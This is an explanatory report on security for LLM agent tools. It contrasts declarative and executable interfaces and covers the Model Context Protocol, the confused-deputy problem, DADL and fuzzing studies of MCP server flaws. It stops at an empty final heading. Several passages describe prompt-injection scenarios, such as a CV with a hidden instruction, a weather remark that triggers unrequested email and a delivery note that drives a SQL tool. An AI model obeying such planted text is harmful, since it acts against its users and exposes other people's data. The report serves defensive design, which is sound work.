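# Declarative and Executable Tool Interfaces for LLM Agents, and Their Security Risks

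## How a language model's text becomes an action

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. An AI agent is a larger system in which ordinary software reads the model's output and acts on it, for instance by looking up a fact, sending an email or changing a file. A tool is a software function that the agent can run, and a tool interface is the part of the system that passes the model's text to the tool. Tool interfaces use the same machinery, but some let the model only name an operation and fill in values, while others run whatever the model writes. Much of an agent's security depends on which kind it has.

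A language model can only produce text, so when an agent sends an email, the model writes a description of the action and another program carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation for Claude, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, explains the same division of labour with OpenAI's models, where the model creates a data structure that describes a call and a separate program executes it. Every effect an agent has on the world therefore passes through conventional code. A programmer chose what that code accepts, and the code runs with the rights of a particular account.

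### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a coat in Paris today. The model's training data cannot contain today's weather, so the developer has supplied a tool, which consists of a handler and a description. The handler is the code that runs when a call arrives, in this case a few lines that query a weather service. The description is written for the model and includes a schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and their types. A program called the orchestrator shows the model each tool's description, reads the model's tool calls and passes them to the handlers.

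The orchestrator starts by adding the tool's name, description and schema to the model's input:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report today's weather in one city",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "units": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

According to this schema, every call must include a city, as text, and may include a unit, which has only two permitted values. The description is in plain English because a language model will process it. OpenAI explains in its developer guide, *Function calling*, that it inserts such definitions into the system message (the standing text at the head of a conversation) in a syntax on which it has trained the model. The definitions take up part of the limited amount of text the model can handle at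 once, and OpenAI bills for them like any other input. They do not include the handler's code. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the schema and, later, the result. The model therefore cannot check that the description matches the code.

The model now writes a tool call, the structured text in which it names a tool and gives the arguments:

```json
{ "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "city": "Paris", "units": "celsius" } }
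```

The call has no effect outside the conversation until the orchestrator acts on it. The orchestrator detects the call, parses the text into values and picks the handler for the named tool. To help with detection, Anthropic's system labels the response with the reason the model stopped, in this case tool use. In OpenAI's sample code, a short list of cases links `get_weather` to one function and `send_email` to another, and any other name raises an error. One response can contain several calls, each with its own identifier so that the orchestrator can match results to calls.

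Parsing is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's Python sample reads the arguments with a JSON parser, which can only produce data. The first sample in Prakash's article passes the same text to Python's `eval`, which runs its input as code, even though the article warns against using `eval` to invoke functions because an attacker could exploit it to run code. A tidier version later in the article omits that line. Since an experienced engineer made this mistake in a tutorial about restricting agents, others will make it in products.

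The handler then takes the word "Paris", adds the developer's access key for the weather service, sends a request and receives a reply. The key never passes through the model. Most tools on Anthropic's platform run inside the developer's application. Anthropic publishes the schemas for some common operations, such as shell commands and file edits, and has trained Claude on them, but the developer's application still runs these tools. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, however, and several rounds of searching can happen before the developer's program receives anything.

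Finally, the orchestrator adds the result to the conversation and sends the definitions, question, call and result back to the model. The result is usually a string, and OpenAI leaves its format to the developer. The model then writes either an answer for the user or another tool call. Anthropic describes this process as a loop that continues as long as the model's responses end in tool calls. The orchestrator can also return errors as text. If a handler rejects a date because it is in the past, for example, the model can use the error message to write a corrected call. The coat question needs only one pass through the loop, but a larger task may need many, and on each pass the model's next call depends on text that earlier handlers returned.

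### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to have to write a separate connection between each AI application and each data source. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic published an open standard to replace these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by its employees David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic's announcement, *Model Context Protocol*, came with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the database system Postgres, among others. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the protocol. It can also offer resources, such as the contents of a file, and prompts, which are reusable templates for working with a model. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, the application gets a list of tools from each server and merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the model writes a call, the application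 intercepts it, routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. The server may run on the user's own machine or across the internet.

Anthropic's competitors adopted the Model Context Protocol. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (Anthropic, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code among the adopters, and reports more than 10,000 active public servers. It also announces that Anthropic gave the protocol to a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. When the protocol's maintainers released the current specification in July, they reported almost half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

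MCP also changes who writes the parts of an agent. Prakash's shopping assistant has three tools, all fixed in its code. With MCP it could discover tools while running, but Prakash observes that the fixed list, though less adaptable, is easier to secure. The descriptions, handlers and results in an MCP-based agent may all come from people the orchestrator's developer has never met. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the MCP specification, requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call. Whether a server implements these protections depends on its author, because MCP standardises tool calling but leaves most security enforcement to the individual server (Zha, Li and colleagues, *Agent Smith in Action*, 2026).

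### Prompt injection

By the time the model answers the question about the coat, its input mixes the developer's standing instructions, the tool description, the user's question and the weather service's response. A language model has no dependable way to keep these apart, as a conventional program can. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, explained why in a warning covered by ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. It said that the model has no internal categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

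Prompt injection takes advantage of this. An outsider puts text where it will enter the model's input, and the model treats it as an instruction. In an example from The Record, a news site, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model in recruitment software to pass the candidate on to interview. The system follows the instruction instead of reading it as part of the document.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent. An indirect injection depends on the agent's tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes attackers who plant instructions in a web page, an email or a PDF for the agent to retrieve. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user, whose ordinary request may lead the agent to fetch the planted text.

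Even the weather tool could carry an injection. Suppose the weather service lets local stations attach free-text remarks to their readings, and someone writes a remark addressed to AI assistants. The handler, working as designed, returns the remark along with the temperature, and the orchestrator adds both to the conversation. If `get_weather` is the agent's only tool, the harm will mostly be limited to a misleading answer. If the agent can also send email, the remark can lead it to send one that the user never asked for. The tool's input schema doesn't show that the text it returns can be risky even though the lookup itself is harmless.

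The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text meant as data runs as part of a database query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the data to the database separately. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns against expecting an equally reliable fix for prompt injection. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to favour genuine instructions or mark which parts of the input are data, but these all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Dehghantanha tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to treat its output like code from an untrusted author. This is a worst-case assumption for designers and does not imply that every planted instruction succeeds.

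### The confused deputy

The NCSC prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the language people used, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to the files in its own system directory so that it could save these statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file, which ordinary users could not access. Someone named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

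The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and the compiler did. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the administrator. When the compiler opened a file, nothing recorded which authority it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its rights on their behalf when they lack those rights themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the debugging file, and could not have given it one for the billing file because the user had none.

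An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, and what each of its tools can access depends on whose credentials the handler runs with. The weather handler uses the developer's key. A handler that sends mail probably uses the user's login. One that reads a company database may use a single service account that all employees share, which can access more than any one employee should see. An MCP server on a laptop normally runs with the rights of the person who started it. An attacker who plants an instruction needs none of these credentials. The model writes the call, the orchestrator forwards it, and the mail system receives a valid login from the right account, so its access check passes, as the compiler's did.

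A server that keeps a shopping basket between calls can return an identifier for the basket, which the model then copies into later calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns that this identifier is only a name and does not grant access, so the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. This check stops one customer from reaching another's basket. It does not stop a prompt injection in the customer's own agent, because the caller is authorised even though the instruction came from someone else.

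Tymshare could repair its compiler, but according to the NCSC, the confusion is inherent in a language model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency's David C advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an injection instead of waiting for a fix. David C adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

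### Attack surface and least privilege

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it. For a chatbot without tools, that is mostly the conversation. The weather agent's attack surface also includes the tool's description, the weather service's reply, and the handler's code and key. Dehghantanha adds the documents an agent searches, its long-term memory, messages from other agents, and the outside software that all of these depend on. A new tool can enlarge the attack surface in two ways, because its results bring in outside text and its handler adds an operation that such text could trigger.

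Least privilege means giving a component only the rights its task needs. The weather handler needs only to reach one service and read one key. If it cannot open the user's files, neither a bug in its code nor a planted instruction can make it do so. MCP also lets a server apply this principle to its tool list by showing each caller only the tools that caller is authorised to use.

At Tymshare, the principle would have protected the billing file, because the compiler had permission to write to the whole directory but needed to write only to its statistics file. It would not have protected the statistics file. The compiler needed to write statistics there, so a user could still have named that file as the place for debugging output. Similarly, an assistant that handles someone's mail needs to read and send messages, but perhaps doesn't need to send any while it is summarising a message from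 a stranger.

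## The difference between describing an operation and executing one

The weather tool's schema requires a city, as text. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) gives the schema of a common database tool, `execute_sql`, which requires a query, also as text. An orchestrator parses and forwards both calls in the same way. The weather handler then puts the city into a request that a programmer has already written, whereas the database handler runs the model's query. The worst a model can do with the weather tool is request the weather for the wrong city, but with the database tool it can do anything that the database account permits.

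### Competing uses of "declarative"

Researchers have not agreed on terms for this difference. They usually call an interface like the weather tool's "declarative," but several groups use that word for other things.

Some researchers use "declarative" for one half of every tool, its description. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business system with 85 tools, each of which has a "declarative" descriptor and a handler. The descriptor holds the tool's name, schemas, risk level and permissions, and the handler executes the operation. A weather lookup and a command shell are alike in this sense, because each has a description for the model and code that runs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) traces both halves to code, since a tool's code defines how to call it as well as what it does.

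Others compare whole tools by what the model has to supply. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) contrast predefined structured calls with "code as action", in which the agent writes a script, often in Python. They consider structured calls safer because their scope is restricted, but awkward for passing information between steps. Scripts handle this well but carry the risks of running unreviewed code. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) makes the same distinction within the software surrounding the model, which may contain either finished functions or an environment for running generated code.

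This comparison of whole tools matters more for security because it separates the weather lookup from the shell. From here on, a declarative interface means one where the model names an operation and supplies values, and code written beforehand determines what runs. In an executable interface, the argument itself is run or applied. `send_email` is declarative however long the email is, because the mail handler only delivers it. A file edit is executable because the handler applies the model's text directly to a file, which may be a program.

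The word "declarative" has at least three other uses. *From Imperative to Declarative* (2025) calls an interface declarative if the model can state the result it wants, such as a scrollbar at 50%, without planning each click and drag. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) uses the word for a way of specifying an agent's whole sequence of steps. The third use is in Chrome's documentation (2026) for WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets websites offer tools to agents. A web developer can use WebMCP's "Declarative API" to turn an ordinary web form into a tool by annotating it, or its "Imperative API" to define a tool in JavaScript. The browser converts the annotated form into a structure that agents use much as they use the JavaScript tools (Klepper, *Declarative API*, 2026). "Declarative" here describes how the developer defines the tool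 and doesn't affect what the model may write.

Security guidance often uses other terms. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends replacing "open-ended" tools, such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL, with more granular ones. Under the definitions above, the shell command is executable but the URL fetch is declarative, because the operation is fixed and the model supplies one value. OWASP still has good reason to group them, because a tool that can fetch any address on the internet can bring in text from anyone, and the address itself can carry information out. A declarative interface limits which operations the model can choose, but it limits the consequences only if the permitted values are also narrow.

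### The range of interfaces

The least powerful tool interfaces are descriptions that do nothing on their own. The best-known format is OpenAPI, a standard for describing REST APIs, a common kind of web service that programs use by sending requests to fixed addresses called endpoints. According to the OpenAPI Initiative's *What is OpenAPI?*, such a description lets people and programs discover what a service can do without access to its source code. Version 3.2 added support for streamed data, among other features (OpenAPI Initiative, *Announcing OpenAPI v3.2*, 2025). But an OpenAPI file cannot send a request, so an agent can use the service only if someone supplies software that turns the values the model produces into a request.

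With that software in place, the agent can call a fixed operation with typed values. Bogliolo's `film_stock` tool, written for a sample film-rental database, accepts a film title and an optional store number. The handler uses them in a query that already contains the rule for deciding whether a copy is available. It passes the title to the database separately from the query text, which prevents SQL injection. A developer can narrow the interface further by removing parameters. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the user has just selected an order, the refund tool should have no parameters, and the application should supply the order number.

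In the middle of the range, the model writes in a restricted language. OpenAI's "custom tools" accept free text, and a developer can attach a grammar, a set of rules that the text must follow. One of OpenAI's sample grammars allows only a date and time in a single format, which leaves the model about as little freedom as a typed field would. A grammar that covered a whole query language would leave it nearly as much freedom as unrestricted text. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) also proposes a restricted design, in which small tool programs use a constrained set of operations.

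At the far end, the model writes general code. OpenAI's sample custom tool, `code_exec`, is defined only by a name and a statement that it executes arbitrary Python. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) argues for this design. An agent that can write SQL, the standard database language, doesn't need a separate tool for each kind of lookup, and one that can write scripts doesn't need a separate tool for each web service. Code is also more precise than a request in English, and people can test a script or preview its effects before running it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) also reports higher accuracy when models use code for long sequences of calls.

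*From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* also argues that "the surface area shrinks" when a handful of general tools replaces many specific ones. Developers do have fewer definitions to maintain, but the attack surface can grow, because one tool that runs Python can perform every operation of the tools it replaced and many that nobody thought to offer. Being able to test code before running it helps only if someone does so. An agent usually writes a script and runs it within seconds, while a programmer can review a declarative tool's handler once, before any attacker can influence it.

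### Why a tool that runs SQL is executable

Computer scientists call SQL a declarative language (see, for example, *sqlelf*, 2024) because a query specifies which rows someone wants and leaves the database software to find them. In an imperative language, a programmer would have to spell out the search, for example by opening a table, going through its rows and keeping the matches.

SQL is declarative because a statement specifies the result and leaves the method to the database. This has no effect on who chooses the operation. A statement that deletes every order is as declarative as one that counts them. If a tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, the model chooses between counting and deleting, so the interface is executable. The handler of a declarative tool may also contain SQL, like the one behind `film_stock`, but a programmer wrote that query and the model cannot alter it.

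### A worked example

In an invented example, a shop's database holds 10,000 orders, 12 of which belong to the customer chatting with the shop's AI assistant. The shop is choosing between two tools for answering questions about deliveries.

The tool `get_order_status` takes an order number. Its handler gets the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model, and runs a prepared query that returns the order's status only if the order belongs to that customer. Whatever number the model writes, the handler can read only that customer's 12 rows and can't change them.

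The other tool, `run_sql`, runs any query under an account that can read, add, change and delete orders. One call could return or delete all 10,000 rows, 9,988 of which are about other people.

A prompt injection might reach the assistant through, for example, a delivery note written by someone outside the shop. Through `get_order_status`, the injected text can at most make the assistant look up the wrong one of the customer's own orders, but through `run_sql` it can make the assistant try anything the database account allows. The model may be equally susceptible to the injection in both cases, and the risk differs only because the tools permit different operations.

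The advantage depends on the handler, however, and a bad one can destroy it:

| Tool and handler | Existing orders within reach | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order_status`, filtering by customer | 12 | 1 (read) |
| `get_order_status`, with no customer filter | 10,000 | 1 (read) |
| `get_order_status`, pasting its argument into the query text under the broad account | up to 10,000 | up to 4 |
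| `run_sql`, under the broad account | 10,000 | 4 (read, add, change, delete) |
| `run_sql`, under a read-only account for all orders | 10,000 | 1 (read) |
| `run_sql`, under a read-only account for this customer's orders | 12 | 1 (read) |

If the programmer forgets the customer filter, anyone who supplies another customer's order number gets that customer's order. The handler returns one order at a time, which slows an attacker down, but the attacker can still get every order. The same happens if the schema has a field for the customer's identity and the handler uses whatever the model writes there without checking it. Pasting the order number into the text of the query is worse, because it allows SQL injection. The tool then has a declarative schema and an executable handler, much like the sample in Prakash's tutorial that passed arguments to `eval`. The tool looks the same to the model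 in all three versions, because the model is never given the handler's code.

The last row of the table shows that an executable tool can match the good handler on both counts if the database enforces the limits. A query could still read the delivery address or anything else stored with the order, while `get_order_status` returns only a status. Bogliolo adds that even a read-only query tool allows queries heavy enough to exhaust the database.

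Real systems contain both the careful and the careless pattern. Pan and Hou's system filters results by the caller's place in the organisation, so a store manager who searches for support tickets gets only those from their own store, although the tool can search all tickets. Bogliolo's rental database has a tool called `customer_account_summary`. Its queries are fixed and its values are typed, but it will summarise the account of any customer the model names. That suits the benchmark's tasks, which mostly sound like requests from a shop clerk. If the business offered the same tool to its customers, any customer could get a summary of another's account.

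Bogliolo also measured small models' performance with each kind of interface. Four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted seventeen tasks about the rental business. They averaged 0.666 out of 1 with a single tool for running SQL, and 0.939 with five declarative tools designed around the business. With a third set of tools, also declarative but designed with less care, they averaged 0.605, below plain SQL. Bogliolo developed the best set against the same seventeen tasks used to score it, and today's leading models write much better SQL than these did, so the size of the gap probably won't carry over to other tasks and stronger models. The failure of the third set is more informative. Those tools prevented the models from writing their own queries but still left them the difficult parts of the work. If a shop adopts declarative tools for security but designs them poorly, its staff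 will soon want to go back to the SQL tool.

The experiment included no attacks. Bogliolo instead bases the security claim on the design, arguing that an injection can still influence which tool the model picks but cannot rewrite the query behind it. The argument is sound for well-written handlers, because the query text never passes through the model.

### Reading and writing

People who classify tools for security more often ask whether a tool can change anything. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), for example, divides an agent's tools into those that only retrieve data and those that modify an external system.

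The most developed version comes from a January 2025 workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, reports that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. The participants proposed seven ways to build one: by function, access, risk, reliability, form of use, ease of monitoring, and the agent's freedom to act without the user. Some of these depend on more than the tool itself. For instance, a tool's risk varies with where a company deploys it. NIST did not choose among the seven, and some participants favoured combining them.

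NIST then developed two taxonomies, one of which sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. Within action, it separates running code from using "software extensions" such as a calendar, which comes close to the distinction between executable and declarative tools. But it lists an internal database under perception, whether the agent reaches it through a fixed lookup or through SQL that could also delete records.

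NIST's other taxonomy is a grid that combines a tool's permissions with the trustworthiness of its surroundings, and gives an example of an agent system for each combination:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval from a document collection | Use of one application's screens or API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

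A deep-research agent reads the open web and writes a report. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The rows of the grid differ in their exposure to prompt injection. The two read-only systems have the same permissions, but strangers can plant text on the web far more easily than in a company's document collection. A successful injection could change more in systems further to the right.

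The grid does not show whether a tool runs its argument. Declarative and executable tools can each be read-only or able to write. The shop's `get_order_status` is declarative and only reads. A `cancel_order` tool with a single field for the order number would be declarative and would write. A coding agent's shell is executable and writes. People tend to overlook the fourth combination, an executable tool that only reads. *Taxi* (2026) describes a system for analysing records of what agents have done, in which engineers and agents use an `execute_sql` tool. The user first selects a scope, and each query then runs within it as read-only SQL, so the model can compose queries freely but cannot change the data.

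An operator can also move an agent from one column of the grid to another without changing the interface. In *MATRA* (2026), a risk assessment of the agent OpenClaw, the agent could write to a database without restriction by default, but giving it a read-only database role blocked every write. NIST likewise notes that developers may limit writing either by choosing restricted tools or by constraining tools that would otherwise be almost unlimited, such as code execution.

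For the shop, a read-only tool would keep the agent from deleting orders but would still expose 9,988 other customers' orders. Making the tool declarative would prevent improvised queries, but it could still let the agent cancel every order at once. A designer has to decide separately whether the tool is read-only, whether it is declarative, and whose data it can reach.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has standard labels that a server can use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or connected to the outside world. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers, in which 26.0% had none of these labels. The most common combination, at 39.9%, marked the tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, and connected to the outside world. None of the four labels covers whether a tool executes its argument,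 so `execute_sql` with a read-only account and a fixed lookup could have identical labels.

### DADL, a declarative language for tools

*DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) presents a language for declaring tools. Each DADL file describes one REST API in YAML, a plain-text format common in configuration files. A single shared program, the runtime, reads the files, holds the access keys and sends the requests. An organisation can therefore add a service by writing a file instead of building and running another MCP server. Dunkel cites a study by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official MCP servers, in which 92% of the tools did little more than pass requests to an existing API. For tools like these, a description and a shared runtime can replace much of the custom code.

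An entry for the invented shop might read:

```yaml
list_orders:
  method: GET
  path: /orders
  access: read
  description: "List orders"
```

OpenAPI could describe the same endpoint, but Dunkel points out that its purpose is documentation. It has no labels for how dangerous an operation is, no place for practical hints to a model, and no mechanism for carrying out what it describes. DADL adds all of these. Its four standard access levels are read, write, admin and dangerous. Whoever writes the file has to assign them, because the type of web request is a poor guide to how dangerous an operation is. Searches often use POST, which normally sends data, while a GET request, which normally reads data, might reset a cache.

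The main security benefit, which Dunkel calls Declarative Closure, is that a reviewer can list every endpoint a DADL file's tools can address by reading the file. An MCP server written in ordinary code offers no such guarantee, because it can construct new addresses while running. The review may still be long, as the GitHub file has nearly 2,700 lines. It also covers only endpoints. The entry above shows that an agent can list orders, but how many the shop's server returns depends on code outside the file. The access level also has no effect unless the runtime enforces it.

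Dunkel also used DADL's public registry, which has 1,833 tools for 20 services, to estimate how many tokens tool definitions add to a model's input. Listing every tool's name, description and schema in the usual way would take about 142,000 tokens, or 71% of a 200,000-token limit, before the user has asked anything. That is about 77 tokens per tool, but other catalogues may use more. Dunkel estimates that a GitHub server with about 200 endpoints would take 50,000 tokens, or 250 per tool.

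DADL's solution, Code Mode, reduces the initial context to about 1,000 tokens, although each search and call adds more. The model starts with only two tools. It uses `search` to find the operations it needs and `execute` to run a short JavaScript program that calls them. The person who writes the file defines the tools declaratively, but the model uses them through an executable interface.

That is a large drawback if the only aim is to save space. OpenAI's tool search also loads definitions when the model needs them, and the model can still make ordinary structured calls. JavaScript adds the ability to filter and combine results from several services in one step.

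Dunkel acknowledges that Code Mode makes security harder. Software can check an ordinary call against its schema before anything runs. In Code Mode it has to analyse a program instead, and an injected instruction can produce sequences of calls that nobody anticipated. The runtime limits the damage by checking the user's permissions on every call inside the program. It also blocks direct access to files and the network, stops programs that run too long and caps the number of calls. Dunkel does not prove that this sandbox is secure, and leaves open whether it can resist deliberately hostile code.

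## What a tool's description does not guarantee

Schema validation confirms that a tool call has the required fields and that each value has the right type. A call can pass and still be unsafe, either because a value is harmful or because the tool does not behave as described. The handler is responsible for catching harmful values. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in way to verify that a tool's description matches its code.

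### Strings that need different checks

A database query has the type "string", like the city in the weather tool. File paths and web addresses usually have that type too, but they need very different checks.

For a path, the handler must resolve any links and any steps up to parent folders, then confirm that the resulting file is inside the permitted folder. A tool that fails to do this has a path traversal flaw. For a web address, the handler must determine which machine the request will reach, because an innocent-looking name can lead to a computer inside the company's own network. What a query can do depends on which operations and rows the database account allows, as with the shop's `run_sql`.

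A schema can restrict a string to listed values or a certain pattern, which is enough for a temperature unit. But only code running at the time of the request can check whether a path stays inside a folder, which depends on the files on the disk, or where an address leads, which depends on the network at that moment.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes screenshots of web pages. Its schema requires a URL, with a description saying it should be the URL of a webpage, but the server checks only that the text is formatted as a URL. The tool also accepted URLs of files on the server's disk and returned screenshots of their contents. Those calls fit the schema and caused no crash, so only the word "webpage" in the description indicated that the tool should have refused them.

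### The same flaw in five organisations

Large organisations make this mistake as well. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed a server-side request forgery. In this flaw, a server builds a request from an address someone else supplies, without checking where the address leads. Whoever influences the agent can then choose which machines the server contacts, including internal ones that outsiders cannot reach.

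Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the toolbox cleaned up the values that users could control, but the component that sent requests didn't adequately limit redirects, by which one web server passes a visitor on to another. It also didn't check the IP address of the machine it was about to contact. A web address could therefore look acceptable and still lead somewhere forbidden. Spain's cybersecurity institute rated the flaw as high severity in its own entry on 31 July (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026)). Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and a guard against domain names that start pointing to a different machine after the check.

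JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools for fetching content. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five flaws. In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The five fixes support this prediction, although most of the details outside Google's case come from Mohiuddin's own account. They don't show how common the flaw is, since anyone who searches many servers for one mistake will find examples. In a June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Mohiuddin also complains that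 the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements. The July version requires servers to validate every input, but its page on tools doesn't explain how to validate an address.

### How ToFu turns descriptions into tests

Ananto and colleagues used fuzzing, an automated way of testing a program with many varied inputs, to measure how often tools fail to enforce the restrictions in their descriptions. Conventional fuzzers look for crashes, so they would miss most of these flaws. For example, a tool that reads a file outside the folder it is restricted to returns the file without crashing.

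In their threat model, the researchers trust the orchestrator to present each tool faithfully and pass on calls that fit the schema, but they trust neither the model nor the tool. An attacker can influence anything the model takes in, including prompts, retrieved documents and the results of other tools, so the researchers treat every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile. They consider a tool vulnerable if it accepts such an argument and so breaks a restriction that its description implies. They mostly set aside whether an attacker could get a particular model to write the argument, but they did find that six orchestration frameworks could dispatch text as a tool call when the model had merely repeated it.

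ToFu has a library of 74 checks, most of them based on a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each check specifies which arguments it suits, which hostile inputs to try, how a safe tool would behave and what counts as evidence of a violation. GPT-4.1 reads each tool's description and schema and selects the relevant checks, three per tool on average. For example, if the description calls an argument a file within the workspace, GPT-4.1 should select the check for path traversal. It also writes rules for how the tool should handle bad input, such as raising an error or returning an empty list, and suggests about 11 starting inputs.

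The fuzzer then varies those inputs for 60 seconds per tool, always keeping to the schema. GPT-4.1 has no part in deciding whether a result is a violation. For Python servers, ToFu records the files, processes and network connections that the tool opens. ToFu cannot do this for JavaScript servers, so it mainly checks whether the tool accepts inputs that it should have refused.

The researchers also ran ToFu with parts of it switched off. Without GPT-4.1's selection of checks, ToFu reported no path traversal, compared with about 100 unverified reports in each normal run. When they ran every check on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. A tester needs to know what a string is for, which the schema's type alone doesn't specify.

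### What ToFu found

The servers came from MCPCorpus, an existing dataset, and most of them dropped out before testing:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in MCPCorpus | 13,875 |
| At least ten stars on GitHub, not archived, not a client, duplicates removed | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Code available, with at least one tool | 1,404 |
| Installed and listed its tools | 482 |
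| Ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| Completed at least one call successfully | 273 |

Many servers were excluded because they failed to install, crashed on startup or needed an account with an outside service. The final 273 therefore overrepresent servers that work without a login, and probably underrepresent servers for company email or customer records, where a flaw could do more damage.

ToFu produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 confirmed bugs. One bug can affect several tools, and these affected 343 tools on 118 of the 273 servers (43%). That is about 10% of the servers' 3,405 tools, but each full run executed only about 1,500 tools, and among those the share would be around 23%.

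| Kind of bug | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns part of its input without making it safe to display |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Input can add false entries to the server's log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts addresses it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data that should stay private |
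| Command injection | 3 | Input meant as data runs as an operating-system command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool does not clean up after itself |

Reflected output and log injection account for 173 of the bugs, or 68%. ToFu tests for both on every call. Both are often minor, because reflected output becomes a familiar web vulnerability only if a browser displays it as part of a page, and a false log entry mainly hampers later incident investigations. The 64 path traversal bugs are more worrying because they can expose or overwrite files unrelated to the tool's job. On the testing machine, one server deleted files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit.

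The three command injection bugs do not measure how often agents' tools run dangerous commands, because the researchers did not count a script runner as vulnerable for running a script. VIPER-MCP, another testing system they tried on the same servers, confirmed four exploits on servers where ToFu found nothing, all in tools meant to execute code or commands. In this report's terms, ToFu looks for tools that break the restrictions in their descriptions, and an executable tool's description may not contain any. About 31% of the Python repositories and 33% of the JavaScript ones contained code that runs operating-system commands.

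The 253 bugs are also only some of those in these servers. Three identical runs each reported between 427 and 436 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. ToFu also missed some real bugs, including five request forgeries in one WordPress server, because GPT-4.1 had picked a check that works only for Python. Together, the five other methods compared flagged 198 servers, including 110 of the 118 that ToFu flagged. They look for different things, from suspicious words in descriptions to failures that an ordinary user would notice, so their higher total does not mean they are better at finding the same flaws.

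### Whether models stay within the schema

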